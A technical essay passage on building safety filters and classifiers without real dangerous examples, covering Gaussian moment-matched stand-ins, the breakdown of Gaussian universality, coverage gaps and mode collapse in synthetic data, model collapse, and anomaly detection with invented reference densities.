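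When the covariances differ, a Gaussian stand-in generally gives the wrong boundary even if the base rates are equal. Zabolotnii proves that, with two or more features and a smooth density, the quadratic formula gives the correct log-odds only for Gaussian classes, leaving aside the case where the classes have the same centre and proportional covariances. He also compared the quadratic discriminant with a classifier that estimates φ from labelled data, using six financial series. The second classifier did better on the three series with the heaviest tails, including oil and the S&P 500, and the two tied on the other three. His tests showed that the financial data are not exactly elliptical, so the result suggests that correcting for the tails helps even when the data fit the theory only roughly.

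A simpler correction keeps the quadratic formula and changes its threshold. *Robust Generalised Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2020) uses a version from Bose and colleagues, in which a constant c multiplies the term that compares the two spreads. Setting c = 1 gives the ordinary quadratic discriminant, and the user picks the c that gives the fewest errors on labelled data. A builder whose only dangerous examples came from a Gaussian would end up with c = 1, because that is the best value for Gaussian data.

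### A dangerous class in two clusters

The Laplace classes each had a single peak. Suppose instead that the dangerous class has two, one on each side of the benign class, as with equipment that is dangerous when it is too cold or too hot. Benign inputs follow N(0,1). Half of the dangerous inputs follow N(−3, 0.5²) and half follow N(3, 0.5²), and the two classes have equal base rates.

For positive x, the dangerous density is almost the same as that of the right-hand cluster alone. That cluster holds half the class but is half as wide as the benign class, so its peak is as high as the benign peak. The two densities are equal where 2(x − 3)² = x²/2, which gives x = 2 and x = 6. The best rule therefore flags inputs whose distance from zero is between 2 and 6. The outer limit hardly matters because almost no inputs lie beyond it.

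The dangerous class as a whole has mean 0 and variance 3² + 0.5² = 9.25. The Gaussian with those moments has its peak at zero, in the middle of the benign class. About a quarter of its examples fall between −1 and 1, where only about three in 100,000 real dangerous inputs lie. Setting its density equal to the benign density gives

x² = ln(9.25) / (1 − 1/9.25) ≈ 2.49

so the classifier flags everything beyond ±1.58.

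| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Training data | Inputs flagged | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real | Beyond ±2 | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 1 | Matched Gaussian | Beyond ±1.58 | 11.4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | Real | Beyond ±1.65 | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | Matched Gaussian | All | 100% | 0% |

When misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the stand-in raises total error from 3.4% to 5.8%. It doesn't make the filter usefully cautious, though someone who worries mainly about misses might welcome the extra false alarms. If the operator treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the filter flags every input, because the Gaussian places so many imaginary dangerous inputs around zero. With real data, a filter could use the same weighting and flag only about one benign input in ten.

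A linear discriminant does even worse here, with an error of 50%, because both classes have the same mean and it has no direction in which to separate them.

Moment matching can also increase misses. In the earlier example, 98% of the dangerous class lay around 3 and 2%, the coded requests, lay around −5. The whole class has mean 2.84 and variance 2.24, and the coded requests account for more than half of that variance. Even if the builder somehow learns both numbers exactly, the matched Gaussian leads to a classifier that flags inputs above 1.34 or below −5.93, which catches only about 3% of the coded requests. Its excess error is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a stand-in that ignores the coded requests. The Gaussian spreads the extra variance from the coded requests evenly to both sides of the mean, so it mostly widens the main group.

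Milder departures from normality tend to increase error less. *Statistical applications of the multivariate skew-normal distribution* (2009) compares Fisher's linear rule with the best rule for pairs of skew-normal classes (lopsided versions of Gaussians). Fisher's rule had a slightly higher total error, but for some pairs the two rules classified a considerable share of cases differently. Two filters with nearly the same error rate can therefore let through different dangerous inputs.

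### Why many features can make data look Gaussian

The case for moment matching is stronger for real classifiers, which usually have hundreds or thousands of features. A linear classifier computes a score, a weighted sum of the features, and flags inputs whose score is high enough. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small and roughly independent contributions is close to normal, whatever distribution each contribution has. The score's mean and variance depend only on the mean and covariance of the features. So if the score is normal in each class, replacing each class's data with Gaussian data that has the same mean and covariance shouldn't change the error rate.

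This is called Gaussian universality. Several research groups have proved versions of it, and others have observed that formulas derived for Gaussian data predict error rates on real images well. If it held everywhere, building a linear probe on a language model's activations would require only their means and covariances.

The weak point is that training does not pick its weights at random. It puts weight on the directions that separate the classes, and if there are only a few of those, their contributions do not average out. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, work out exactly when this matters for a broad class of models. Each input is a combination of independent factors:

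x = Σ (y sₖ + eₖ) vₖ

The label y is +1 or −1, each vₖ is a fixed direction, and each eₖ is symmetric random noise with variance 1. A small number q of the factors are informative, meaning their mean depends on the label (sₖ > 0), and the rest are pure noise. The classifier is linear and minimises a smooth convex loss plus a penalty on large weights. The numbers of features and training examples grow in proportion to each other while q stays fixed.

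Under these assumptions, Mai and Liao prove that the score of a new input behaves like

r = y m + σẽ + ψ₁e₁ + … + ψ_q e_q

Here m, σ and the ψ's are constants that depend on the data and the loss. The term ẽ is a standard normal variable that comes from averaging over many factors, so the shape of the pure-noise factors' distributions does not affect the score. The noise in each informative factor keeps its own distribution in the score.

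They draw two separate conclusions. The first is that a classifier trained and run on the real data has the same error rate as one trained and run on the matched Gaussian data if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. This affects whether a builder can use an error rate measured on Gaussian data in place of the real one.

The other result concerns the classifier itself, which is closer to what someone training on a stand-in wants to know. Classifiers trained on real data and on matched Gaussian data are equally accurate on any given test set if and only if the informative noise is Gaussian or the loss is, up to rescaling, the squared loss (y − score)²/2.

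The squared-loss exception reflects a limitation of the loss. A classifier trained with squared loss learns only from means and covariances, even when it has real data, so replacing that data with a matched Gaussian makes it no worse. One of Mai and Liao's simulations has two informative factors. The first is 1.5y plus noise that is always +1 or −1, and the second is 0.5y plus standard normal noise. The first factor is 2.5 or 0.5 in one class and −0.5 or −2.5 in the other, so a classifier could use its sign alone and never err. Squared loss instead weights the factors in the ratio 1.5 to 0.5, based on their means and covariances. With those weights, noise in the second factor causes errors on about 1.1% of inputs, however much data there is. A test on matched Gaussian data would also overstate the error, putting it at 5.7%.

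In their simulation of this case, with 200 features and 800 training examples, the logistic loss (used in logistic regression) gave higher accuracy than the squared loss, even after the penalty was tuned for each. It had no such advantage on the matched Gaussian data. Another simulation had 600 training examples and 200 factors, only one of which was informative. With uniform noise in the 199 uninformative factors and Gaussian noise in the informative one, the scores looked just like those from fully Gaussian data, but uniform noise in the informative factor alone was enough to make them look different.

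Mai and Liao tested the theory on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale photographs of clothing, using 512 training images. For classes 4 and 5, coats and sandals, the main informative directions were strongly lopsided, and classifiers had clearly different accuracy on the images and on Gaussian data with the same moments. Training on the Gaussian data was practically as good as training on the images with the squared loss, as the theory predicts, but not with two other losses. For classes 3 and 7, dresses and sneakers, the informative directions were close to Gaussian, and the matched data gave similar results throughout. The photographs do not follow the factor model exactly, and lopsided noise violates its assumption of symmetry, so the agreement suggests that the conditions are useful beyond the cases the proof covers.

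Earlier evidence for universality on Fashion-MNIST is weaker than it looks. Mai and Liao point out that Dandi and colleagues, who found it, trained on images from a generative network fitted to the dataset, not on the photographs themselves. Nor can anyone check the condition in Dandi and colleagues' theorem from the data distribution alone, because it refers to the trained classifier.

Universality can also fail when all features share a random scale. If some inputs are large in every feature and others are small in every feature, adding up more features does not average the difference away. Mai and Liao cite several results of this kind for elliptical data. A rough analogue in text might be a long document that scores high on many features because of its length.

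### A wider theory and a failure on handwritten digits

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, extend this analysis to many more kinds of data, including regression problems. They separate three properties that earlier work had often run together: whether the error rate matches that on Gaussian data, whether the score is Gaussian, and whether the trained weights are. In their theory, the score is approximately

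xᵀμ* + α*z

where μ* is the average of the trained weights over possible training sets, z is an independent standard normal variable and α* measures how much the weights vary from one training set to another. The score is Gaussian if and only if xᵀμ* is. In other words, what counts is the shape of the data along the one direction that the classifier relies on.

The formula for μ* and α* rests on a comparison principle that the team conjectures but has not proved. The description of the score also assumes that the trained weights are approximately Gaussian. Their equations do reproduce those that Mai and Liao had proved independently for the special case of the factor model.

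Their simulations support the theory. In one, they drew 30 features from two-peaked distributions and fitted a regression to 50 examples. With a squared-error loss, Gaussian data predicted the test error correctly, even though the score was visibly not Gaussian. When they added absolute error to the loss, the Gaussian prediction failed.

They also tested MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by putting 3s and 6s in one class and 4s and 7s in the other. The scores were far from Gaussian, and a classifier's accuracy on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances differed substantially from its accuracy on the digits. This result holds whether or not the conjecture is true. Each class contained two different digits, much like the two-cluster example, and that may well explain much of the failure. Safety classes are often similar mixtures. "Dangerous chemistry requests", for instance,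 could include naive and expert questions that have little in common.

Having many features therefore doesn't guarantee that the data are roughly Gaussian along the direction a linear probe uses. A builder would have to check this for both classes, which is easy for benign data but requires real examples of the dangerous class. The mean and covariance are not enough, because every shape discussed here is compatible with the same mean and covariance.

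### Networks learn means and covariances first

Neural networks can use more than means and covariances, but they seem to begin with them. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt proposed this in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) summarises their analysis of a very simple network. Its weights first point along the difference between the class means, then rotate towards Fisher's linear discriminant. Non-Gaussian features of the data begin to improve the boundary only after that.

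Refinetti's team had trained networks on increasingly accurate synthetic approximations to real data. Belrose and colleagues reversed this, training image classifiers on real images and testing them on synthetic ones throughout training. In one test, they edited the images of one class so that their mean and covariance matched another's, changing each image as little as possible. If a network relies on those two statistics, it should assign the edited images to the second class. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, one type of network did so for more than 40% of the images after about 1,000 training steps. Random guessing would assign 10% of them to that class, and a network that recognised the original objects would assign far fewer.

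In the other test they sampled new images for each class from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real images in that class. To a person, the CIFAR-10 samples look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs. Networks early in training still classified such images well, and on some datasets a few were more accurate on images with independently drawn pixels than on real ones. With further training, the networks improved on real images but got worse on the synthetic ones, where their accuracy often ended below chance. The decline was small on simple datasets such as MNIST, probably because a digit's mean and covariance are enough to produce a recognisable image of it.

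Because classifiers learn means and covariances before finer structure, training on a stand-in that matches only those moments loses more as training continues. A classifier that stops early or has little data would mostly have used means and covariances anyway. A fully trained one would have learned more from real data, but a Gaussian stand-in has no further structure to learn. In testing, a network fully trained on real images can fail on moment-matched ones because it has learned what real images look like.

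Moment matching has a counterpart in text. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector. Belrose and colleagues prove that if two collections of text have the same frequencies of token combinations up to length k, their vectors have the same moments up to order k. Single-token frequencies correspond to means and pair frequencies to covariances. Giving synthetic requests the right frequencies of words and word pairs is therefore a form of moment matching. Text generated by choosing each token based only on the previous one has roughly the right adjacent pairs, but most of it is gibberish.

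The test of learning order used Pythia, a family of language models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters with public snapshots from throughout training. Within the first few hundred steps, the models became good at predicting text that matched real text only in its single-token or token-pair frequencies. They then got worse at it until about step 1,000. Later the larger models improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer a sequence's pattern while reading it.

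Later studies have found the same order in other models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that language models' predictions track longer and longer token combinations as training proceeds, including in non-transformer models. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats the finding as established. The cause is less settled. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the science of training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues describe researchers as still assembling the pieces needed to explain this kind of bias.

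Structure beyond means and covariances can be slow to learn. In *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), a two-layer network learned a difference in means, then one in covariances, and then made no progress for a long time before it found the remaining structure. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) examines data in which means, covariances and third-order statistics carry no information. With unlimited computing power, the number of examples needed to distinguish such data from Gaussian data grows in proportion to the number of features d. For methods that run in a reasonable time, it appears to grow with d², assuming a widely used conjecture holds. With 1,000 features, that means millions of examples rather than thousands. Matching only means and covariances therefore discards the part of the real data that takes the most examples to learn, and a builder who later obtains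 a few dozen real cases will not recover it from those cases alone.

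## Regions the stand-in does not cover

A Gaussian puts some probability everywhere, so with enough samples every region gets some training data. Other stand-ins leave regions empty. A driving simulator that cannot render fog never produces a foggy crash, no matter how many crashes it simulates. A classifier trained on its output will still give an answer for a foggy scene, even though no foggy examples constrained that answer during training.

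Odunlami and colleagues worked out how bad such answers can be. They assume that the real and synthetic data share the same η, so every synthetic label follows the right rule and the stand-in can differ from the real data only in where the inputs fall. Let p(x) be the density of real inputs and q(x) the density of synthetic inputs, each taken over both classes. Coverage is the share of real inputs that fall where q(x) > 0.

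### Full, partial and no coverage

If coverage is complete and p(x)/q(x) never exceeds a constant C, the average of any non-negative quantity over real inputs is at most C times its average over synthetic ones. Odunlami's team apply this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's estimate of the label probability is from η. The excess error is at most the square root of twice the average divergence, so moving from synthetic to real inputs multiplies the bound by at most √C. If one kind of request makes up 1% of real traffic but only 0.01% of the synthetic data, C is at least 100, and the guarantee is at least ten times looser. As the number of examples grows, the guarantee still improves at the same rate.

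A guarantee also holds when the ratio is unbounded, as long as some power of it above the first has a finite average over synthetic inputs, but the guaranteed rate is slower. Leaving aside the limits of the model class, the bound on excess error shrinks as n^(−1/4) when the ratio is bounded, where n is the number of examples, and as n^(−1/8) when we know only that the average squared ratio is finite. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples in the first case and 256 times as many in the second.

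Suppose the stand-in covers only 95% of real inputs. A classifier could follow the Bayes-optimal rule wherever synthetic data exist and do the opposite everywhere else. It would have the lowest possible error on synthetic data but the highest possible error on the uncovered 5%. If the optimal rule errs on 10% of those uncovered inputs, this classifier errs on 90% of them, which adds 4 percentage points to its overall error.

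If the synthetic data covers none of the real inputs, the same construction applies to all of them. If the best achievable error on real data is 10%, some classifier does as well as possible on the synthetic data but gets 90% of real inputs wrong.

The proof requires a model class flexible enough to come close to this perverse rule. The worst case gets worse as flexibility increases, because a more flexible model can be wrong in more ways where the stand-in has no examples. Flexibility does protect a classifier where the stand-in has some examples but too few, as with the temperature alarm. Importance weighting doesn't help in regions without examples, because it divides by the stand-in's density, which is zero there.

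### Why synthetic tests and small distances miss the problem

The perverse classifier and the Bayes-optimal one differ only on inputs that the stand-in never produces, so they give identical results on any synthetic test, however large. Training may produce either of them or one of the many classifiers in between, depending on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimisation method. The theorem doesn't imply that training produces the worst one.

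A stand-in can have a tiny Wasserstein distance from the real data and still cover none of the real values. In the earlier example, the real values are even multiples of 0.001 and the synthetic values are odd multiples, so a classifier can be right on every synthetic value and wrong on every real one. Making the spacing finer brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero, but the classifier can still be wrong on every real value.

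Such a classifier has to reverse its answer between neighbouring values, and a limit on how fast answers can change rules it out. Let f*(x) = ln[η(x)/(1 − η(x))] be the true log-odds, which is zero on the Bayes-optimal boundary, and let f(x) be the model's estimate of it. A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a fixed amount, L, per unit of distance. Suppose both f and f* have L = 4, and at some synthetic input the model's log-odds are 1 and the true ones are 2. Both are positive, so the model is right at that input. Its answer cannot change within a distance of 1/4, nor the correct answer within 1/2, so the model is also right at every real input less than 1/4 away.

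Each correctly classified synthetic input thus provides a guarantee for a ball around itself. Odunlami and colleagues prove that the excess error is at most the probability that a real input falls outside all of these balls. If the balls contain every real input, the classifier is as good as the best possible one, even if no real input coincides with a synthetic one. A second version of the guarantee adds a multiple of the Wasserstein distance to the usual error terms, so the distance becomes informative once steepness is limited.

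The balls shrink toward zero radius near the boundary, where the log-odds approach zero, so borderline cases get the least protection. A builder can limit the steepness of the model, though a model that changes too slowly may not fit the data. No one can control the steepness of η, which may be very high in text because changing one word can turn an innocent request into a dangerous one.

### Shifted disks and generated animals

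The first experiment tested full coverage, with real inputs on a ring and synthetic inputs on a disk that contained it. Small neural networks trained on either kind of data approached the best error at a similar rate over 100 runs. With few examples, however, results varied much more for the networks trained on synthetic data, because few synthetic points might happen to land on the ring. Odunlami's team conclude that builders should plan for many more synthetic examples than the number of real ones they would need.

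They then started with identical real and synthetic disks and gradually moved the synthetic one away. When they moved it across the decision boundary, one class disappeared from the training data, and the error jumped from near the best achievable to near random guessing. At a shift of about 0.225, the best runs still had the lowest achievable error, while the worst were already at chance. When they moved it along the boundary, both classes stayed in the training data, and the typical run's error remained well below chance level even after the disks no longer overlapped, though runs still varied a lot. For the same loss of coverage, the damage therefore depended on the direction of the shift relative to the boundary, and a builder without real examples does not know that direction.

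The image experiment used eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears, with 1,300 photographs each. A vision-language model captioned every photograph. Three image generators (FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image) produced a counterpart from each of the 10,400 captions, and HunyuanImage 3.0 did so for 1,000 of them, for a total of 32,200 synthetic images. A network trained to tell the photographs from their counterparts was right almost every time, although many of the counterparts look like photographs to a person.

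Perfect separation would mean that real and synthetic inputs do not overlap. Near-perfect separation on a finite sample is weaker evidence, because the generator might still produce real-looking images with very low probability. The synthetic data would then cover the real data, but the density ratio of real to synthetic data would be enormous. In practice the difference may not matter much, since a network can treat the two kinds of image differently in either case.

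A classifier can have low error on synthetic images and still fail on real ones. To show this, one team trained classifiers on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. The classifiers' error was as low as 0.5% on synthetic images and as high as 99.25% on real ones. Anyone choosing between models by synthetic error alone might have picked one of these classifiers.

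But its makers needed real images to build it, and say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce it. They also trained 90 architectures from 14 families normally, using only synthetic images. For each generator, architectures with a lower synthetic error also tended to have a lower real error. Synthetic error accounted for up to 92% of the variation in real error between architectures (r² = 0.92, for Qwen-Image). Since real and synthetic images hardly overlap, the team attribute this to the inductive biases of neural networks, the tendencies that make them prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Perhaps most networks recognise a bear by features that both kinds of image share and ignore the details that distinguish generated images from real ones.

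The correlation is less reassuring for safety filters than for image classifiers. It shows that error on synthetic data can be used to rank architectures, but even the best-ranked one may have high error on real data. The synthetic images also came from captions of real photographs, so each photograph had a synthetic counterpart showing much the same scene. Someone who lacks real dangerous examples has nothing to caption and cannot match them in this way. Failure can also occur without an adversary, as it did when ordinary training failed on the disks that moved across the boundary.

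### How generators lose rare cases

A generator can unintentionally leave regions empty through mode dropping, the failure to produce some of the groups present in the training data. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes this failure in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained against a second network that learns to detect generated output. Training penalises output that looks fake, but may barely penalise a GAN for leaving out a whole group. Maximum likelihood, the older method, multiplies the densities the model assigns to all the training examples, so a near-zero density at any one of them sharply lowers the score. This penalises leaving out a group only if the group appears in the training data.

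Rarity only partly explains what a stand-in leaves out. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared the objects in generated images with those in real ones and found that a GAN could leave out a frequent class, such as people, while keeping a rarer one, such as fountains.

Even a model that has learned the rare cases may seldom produce them, because the usual sampling settings favour likely output. *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes that text generated this way over-represents the most common patterns even if the model matches the data perfectly. One such setting is the temperature T, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Suppose 2% of real dangerous requests use a code, and that a single sampling step determines whether a synthetic request does. At T = 1, a set of 300 examples has a 0.2% chance of containing no coded requests. At T = 0.5, the share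 of coded requests falls from 2% to 0.04%, and the chance of having none in the set rises to 88%.

Asking a model for variety does not reliably produce the rare cases. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 language models and found that uncommon answers exist in the models' weights but rarely appear in their output. When prompted to be unusual, models tended to give the same "unusual" answer. How much this happened varied between releases, even within one company, which suggests that it depends on training choices.

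Image generators have a similar setting. A diffusion model turns noise into an image step by step, and classifier-free guidance changes each step to

γ × (step with the prompt) + (1 − γ) × (step without the prompt)

With γ = 1 the model follows the prompt, and with a larger γ it overshoots in the prompt's direction. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved the equations exactly for a simplified case in which the prompted images form several Gaussian clusters. Guidance exaggerates the features of each cluster and suppresses its outer tail. It also pulls samples towards the one image the model would produce from zero noise, though only up to a limit. They observed both effects in large image generators. A builder who turns up guidance to get clearer examples may therefore get something like the blatant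 stand-in, N(4,1), but with less variety. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) discusses the same shortage of unusual samples under a related form of guidance and tries to correct it during sampling.

Generators that produce better-looking images do not necessarily cover more of the real data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate training sets for 200 ImageNet classes. When the prompts were only class names, classifiers trained on images from newer generators tended to do worse on real photographs. In a smaller test of object detection, average precision was 20.2 after training on real images, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image (2025).

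To find out why some synthetic training sets performed poorly, Adamkiewicz and colleagues used features from a separate vision model to measure the share of real images that had at least one synthetic image nearby. In many of the poor sets, the synthetic images were packed densely around a few typical real ones, and the other real images had none nearby. Classifiers trained on real photographs classified the synthetic images fairly well, so the individual images were recognisable, but the set as a whole was too narrow. Detailed captions improved coverage considerably, but they came from real photographs, which the researchers acknowledge are usually unavailable when someone needs a fully synthetic dataset. The captions did little to improve fine texture, so low coverage was not the only fault.

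### Training on generated data again and again

Losses can accumulate when one model's output becomes the next model's training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Early on, models lose the tails of the original distribution. Later, their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

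The simplest cause of gaps in a stand-in's coverage is chance. If a case has probability 1/M and the sample has M examples, the expected number of copies is one, but the probability of getting none is about 37%. A model that reproduces its training frequencies exactly never generates a case missing from its sample. If each round trains on a fresh sample of M examples from the previous model, the probability that the case has disappeared is 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Limited models and imperfect training add other errors.

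Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, repeatedly on its own output. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. The output therefore still had a long tail, but the tail contained different text from the original. Retaining a random 10% of the original data in each round kept the loss of performance small. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, so part of the narrowing may come from sampling rather than retraining.

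In the main reply, *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight different definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions assume that synthetic data replace all earlier data in each round. On the internet, synthetic text accumulates alongside human text, and studies of accumulating data find that the average error does not grow without limit. Total collapse is also slow in the model of pure chance, where the expected number of rounds before only one case survives is proportional to the number of examples times the entropy of the original distribution. For web-scale data, this could be trillions of rounds. But Schaeffer and colleagues still expect some real tail data and some whole groups to disappear, which can happen while average error stays stable. They say it is unclear how many will disappear and how fast.

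Their objection is convincing for large models trained on the web, but less so for someone building a dangerous class without real examples. If each batch of synthetic attacks provides the examples for generating the next, there are no real attacks to accumulate alongside them. This is close to full replacement, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that variety eventually vanishes under full replacement, whatever the model's capacity. *The One-Word Census* cites work that found a loss of diversity in the first synthetic generation, so even one round may lose the cases that matter.

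Mixing in fresh real data helps but does not remove every error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that, even with this mixture, truncation (stopping the noising process early) alone is enough to make the output drift away from the real data.

Counting the rare examples in synthetic data may not reveal a loss of coverage. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image generators for six rounds on Fashion-MNIST, with handbags as the rare group. They mixed fresh real images with synthetic ones, some of which had added noise. By the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed images of other clothing across the classifier's boundary and scattered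 the real-looking bags. Someone building a filter could miss the same change by checking only that its training set contains enough examples labelled as attacks.

### When the dangerous class is itself a tail

Generators reproduce common cases best, and for many tasks those matter most. For a safety filter, rare cases matter most, because dangerous requests are rare in whatever data the generator learned from, and the most inventive ones are rarer still. Shumailov's team conclude that real data from people is needed where the tails of the distribution matter, but the filter's builder doesn't have that data.

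Losing the tails also moves the boundary for ordinary dangerous inputs, because one of the tails lies next to the benign class. For example, if the two classes are N(0,1) and N(3,1), with equal base rates and costs, the boundary moves when the generator gets the mean right but gives the stand-in too small a standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the stand-in | Inputs flagged | Misses in a synthetic test | Misses on real data | False alarms |
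|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 1.64 to 12.07 | 3.5% | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.89 to 6.11 | 1.3% | 13.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.25 | 2.29 to 4.11 | 0.2% | 37.3% | 1.1% |

As variety falls, the filter does better on the synthetic test but worse in use. In the last row, it misses one dangerous input in 500 on the test but more than a third of real ones, including the most extreme.

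A region without dangerous examples may still contain benign ones. Odunlami and colleagues consider regions with no training data from either class, where the network's answer depends on how it extrapolates and may be right. But when a builder uses a stand-in only for the dangerous class, real benign examples can fall in regions the stand-in misses, as they did among the coded requests around −5. A flexible classifier then learns from correctly labelled data that such inputs are safe, and a larger sample only makes it more confident.

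## Inventing the dangerous class when there are no examples at all

A company watching its network for a kind of intrusion nobody has seen has only ordinary traffic to learn from. It has no averages to match and no attacks for a generator to imitate. A common approach is to make up anomalies and train a classifier to separate them from the ordinary traffic. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, worked out what such a classifier learns.

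### The reference density defines the anomaly

Let μ(x), here a density and not a mean, be the distribution from which the builder draws the made-up anomalies. It takes the place of q1, but the builder picks it without having seen anything from p1. Suppose a share s of the training examples are real benign inputs and the rest come from μ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a training example at x is benign is

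s p0(x) / [s p0(x) + (1 − s) μ(x)]

This exceeds one half when s p0(x) is greater than (1 − s) μ(x), so the best classifier passes x when

p0(x)/μ(x) > ρ, where ρ = (1 − s)/s

ρ is 1 when there are equal numbers of benign and made-up examples, and 3 when there are three made-up examples for each benign one. The classifier flags more inputs at the higher value. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a suitably tuned support vector machine converges to this rule as the amount of data grows.

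If μ is uniform, the classifier passes the regions where benign inputs are dense and flags everything else. Using a uniform μ still involves a choice, because what counts as uniform depends on the units. Suppose a filter looks only at the length of a request. The median benign request has 100 words, and the natural logarithm of the length is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. One builder draws lengths uniformly between 1 and 2,000 words. Another draws them uniformly on a logarithmic scale over the same range, so that 1 to 10 words is as likely as 10 to 100. Both use ρ = 1.

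| Length of request | p0/μ, uniform in words | Decision | p0/μ, uniform in logarithm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 5.6 | Pass | 0.21 | Flag |
| 100 words | 8.0 | Pass | 3.0 | Pass |
| 400 words | 0.76 | Flag | 1.2 | Pass |

Each classifier is the best possible for its own training data, and no amount of more benign data would show which is right about the 10-word request. Builders who don't invent anomalies face the same problem, because many popular density estimates, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour methods, implicitly assume a uniform μ.

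If the aim is only to find unusual inputs, μ and ρ cannot be wrong, because they define "unusual". But a safety filter has to find dangerous inputs, and the builder's choice of μ does not determine which inputs are dangerous. The rule above gives the Bayes-optimal boundary if μ = p1 and ρ = π/(1 − π), or if μ satisfies the sign condition. Otherwise there is what Steinwart and colleagues call a model error, and a detector can be nearly perfect against μ while doing badly on the real dangerous class. Their test on 16 months of one computer's network traffic compared four methods against a uniform μ, so it measured how tightly each method enclosed the normal traffic, not how many intrusions it would catch.

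### Danger among ordinary inputs

A detector of this kind with a uniform μ cannot catch some kinds of dangerous input without also flagging most benign ones. Suppose benign inputs follow N(0,1) and dangerous ones follow N(0.5, 0.05²), with equal base rates. The dangerous inputs then form a narrow cluster in the middle of the benign traffic, perhaps requests about one precursor chemical. With μ uniform from −10 to 10 and ρ = 1, the classifier passes everything within 2.04 of zero, including the whole cluster. To catch even half of the cluster, the builder would have to raise ρ until the classifier flagged everything more than 0.5 from zero, which includes 62% of benign inputs.

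The classes are fairly easy to separate. At the centre of the cluster, the likelihood ratio (dangerous to benign) is about 23. The Bayes-optimal classifier flags inputs between 0.38 and 0.63, catching 99% of the dangerous ones with 9% false alarms. But nothing in the benign data indicates that this band matters.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a more accurate model of the benign data can even make detection worse. In their example, benign inputs follow N(0,1), outliers follow N(2,1), and the detector ranks inputs by their density under a fitted normal distribution. With the correct fit, it ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random benign input 86% of the time. With a fitted mean that is far too low, it does so 92% of the time, because it no longer ranks low values as unusual.

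### Why random noise fails with many features

With one or two features, uniform samples reach every region of the input space. If realistic inputs, benign or dangerous, occupy half the range of each feature, a uniform sample lands among them one time in four with two features, but about once in 10³⁰ draws with a hundred. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and in practice every uniform sample of that size looks like television static. A network can tell photographs from static by checking whether neighbouring pixels are similar, so training does not force its boundary close to the benign data.

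Estimating the benign density directly still relies on an implicit stand-in for the dangerous class. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that ranking inputs by their density gives the same order as an ideal classifier trained to separate benign data from uniform noise. This ranking can be badly wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fitted a density model to the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model rated a random house number as less likely than a random CIFAR-10 photograph only 16% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

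They also tried adding noise to benign images and using the results as anomalies. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern, a source cue, and got no better at detecting other anomalies.

### Outlier exposure

Their alternative, outlier exposure, uses a large, varied collection of real data as stand-in anomalies. The collection contains neither the benign data nor the test anomalies. For CIFAR-10, the method works as follows.

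1. Train a classifier on the ten normal classes.
2. Take 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, and remove those that also appear in CIFAR.
3. Train for ten more epochs on both. For a normal image, the loss is the usual −log f_y(x), where f_y(x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. For an outlier, the loss is 0.5 times the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output, which is lowest when every class gets 10%.
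4. In use, flag an input if its highest class probability is below a threshold.

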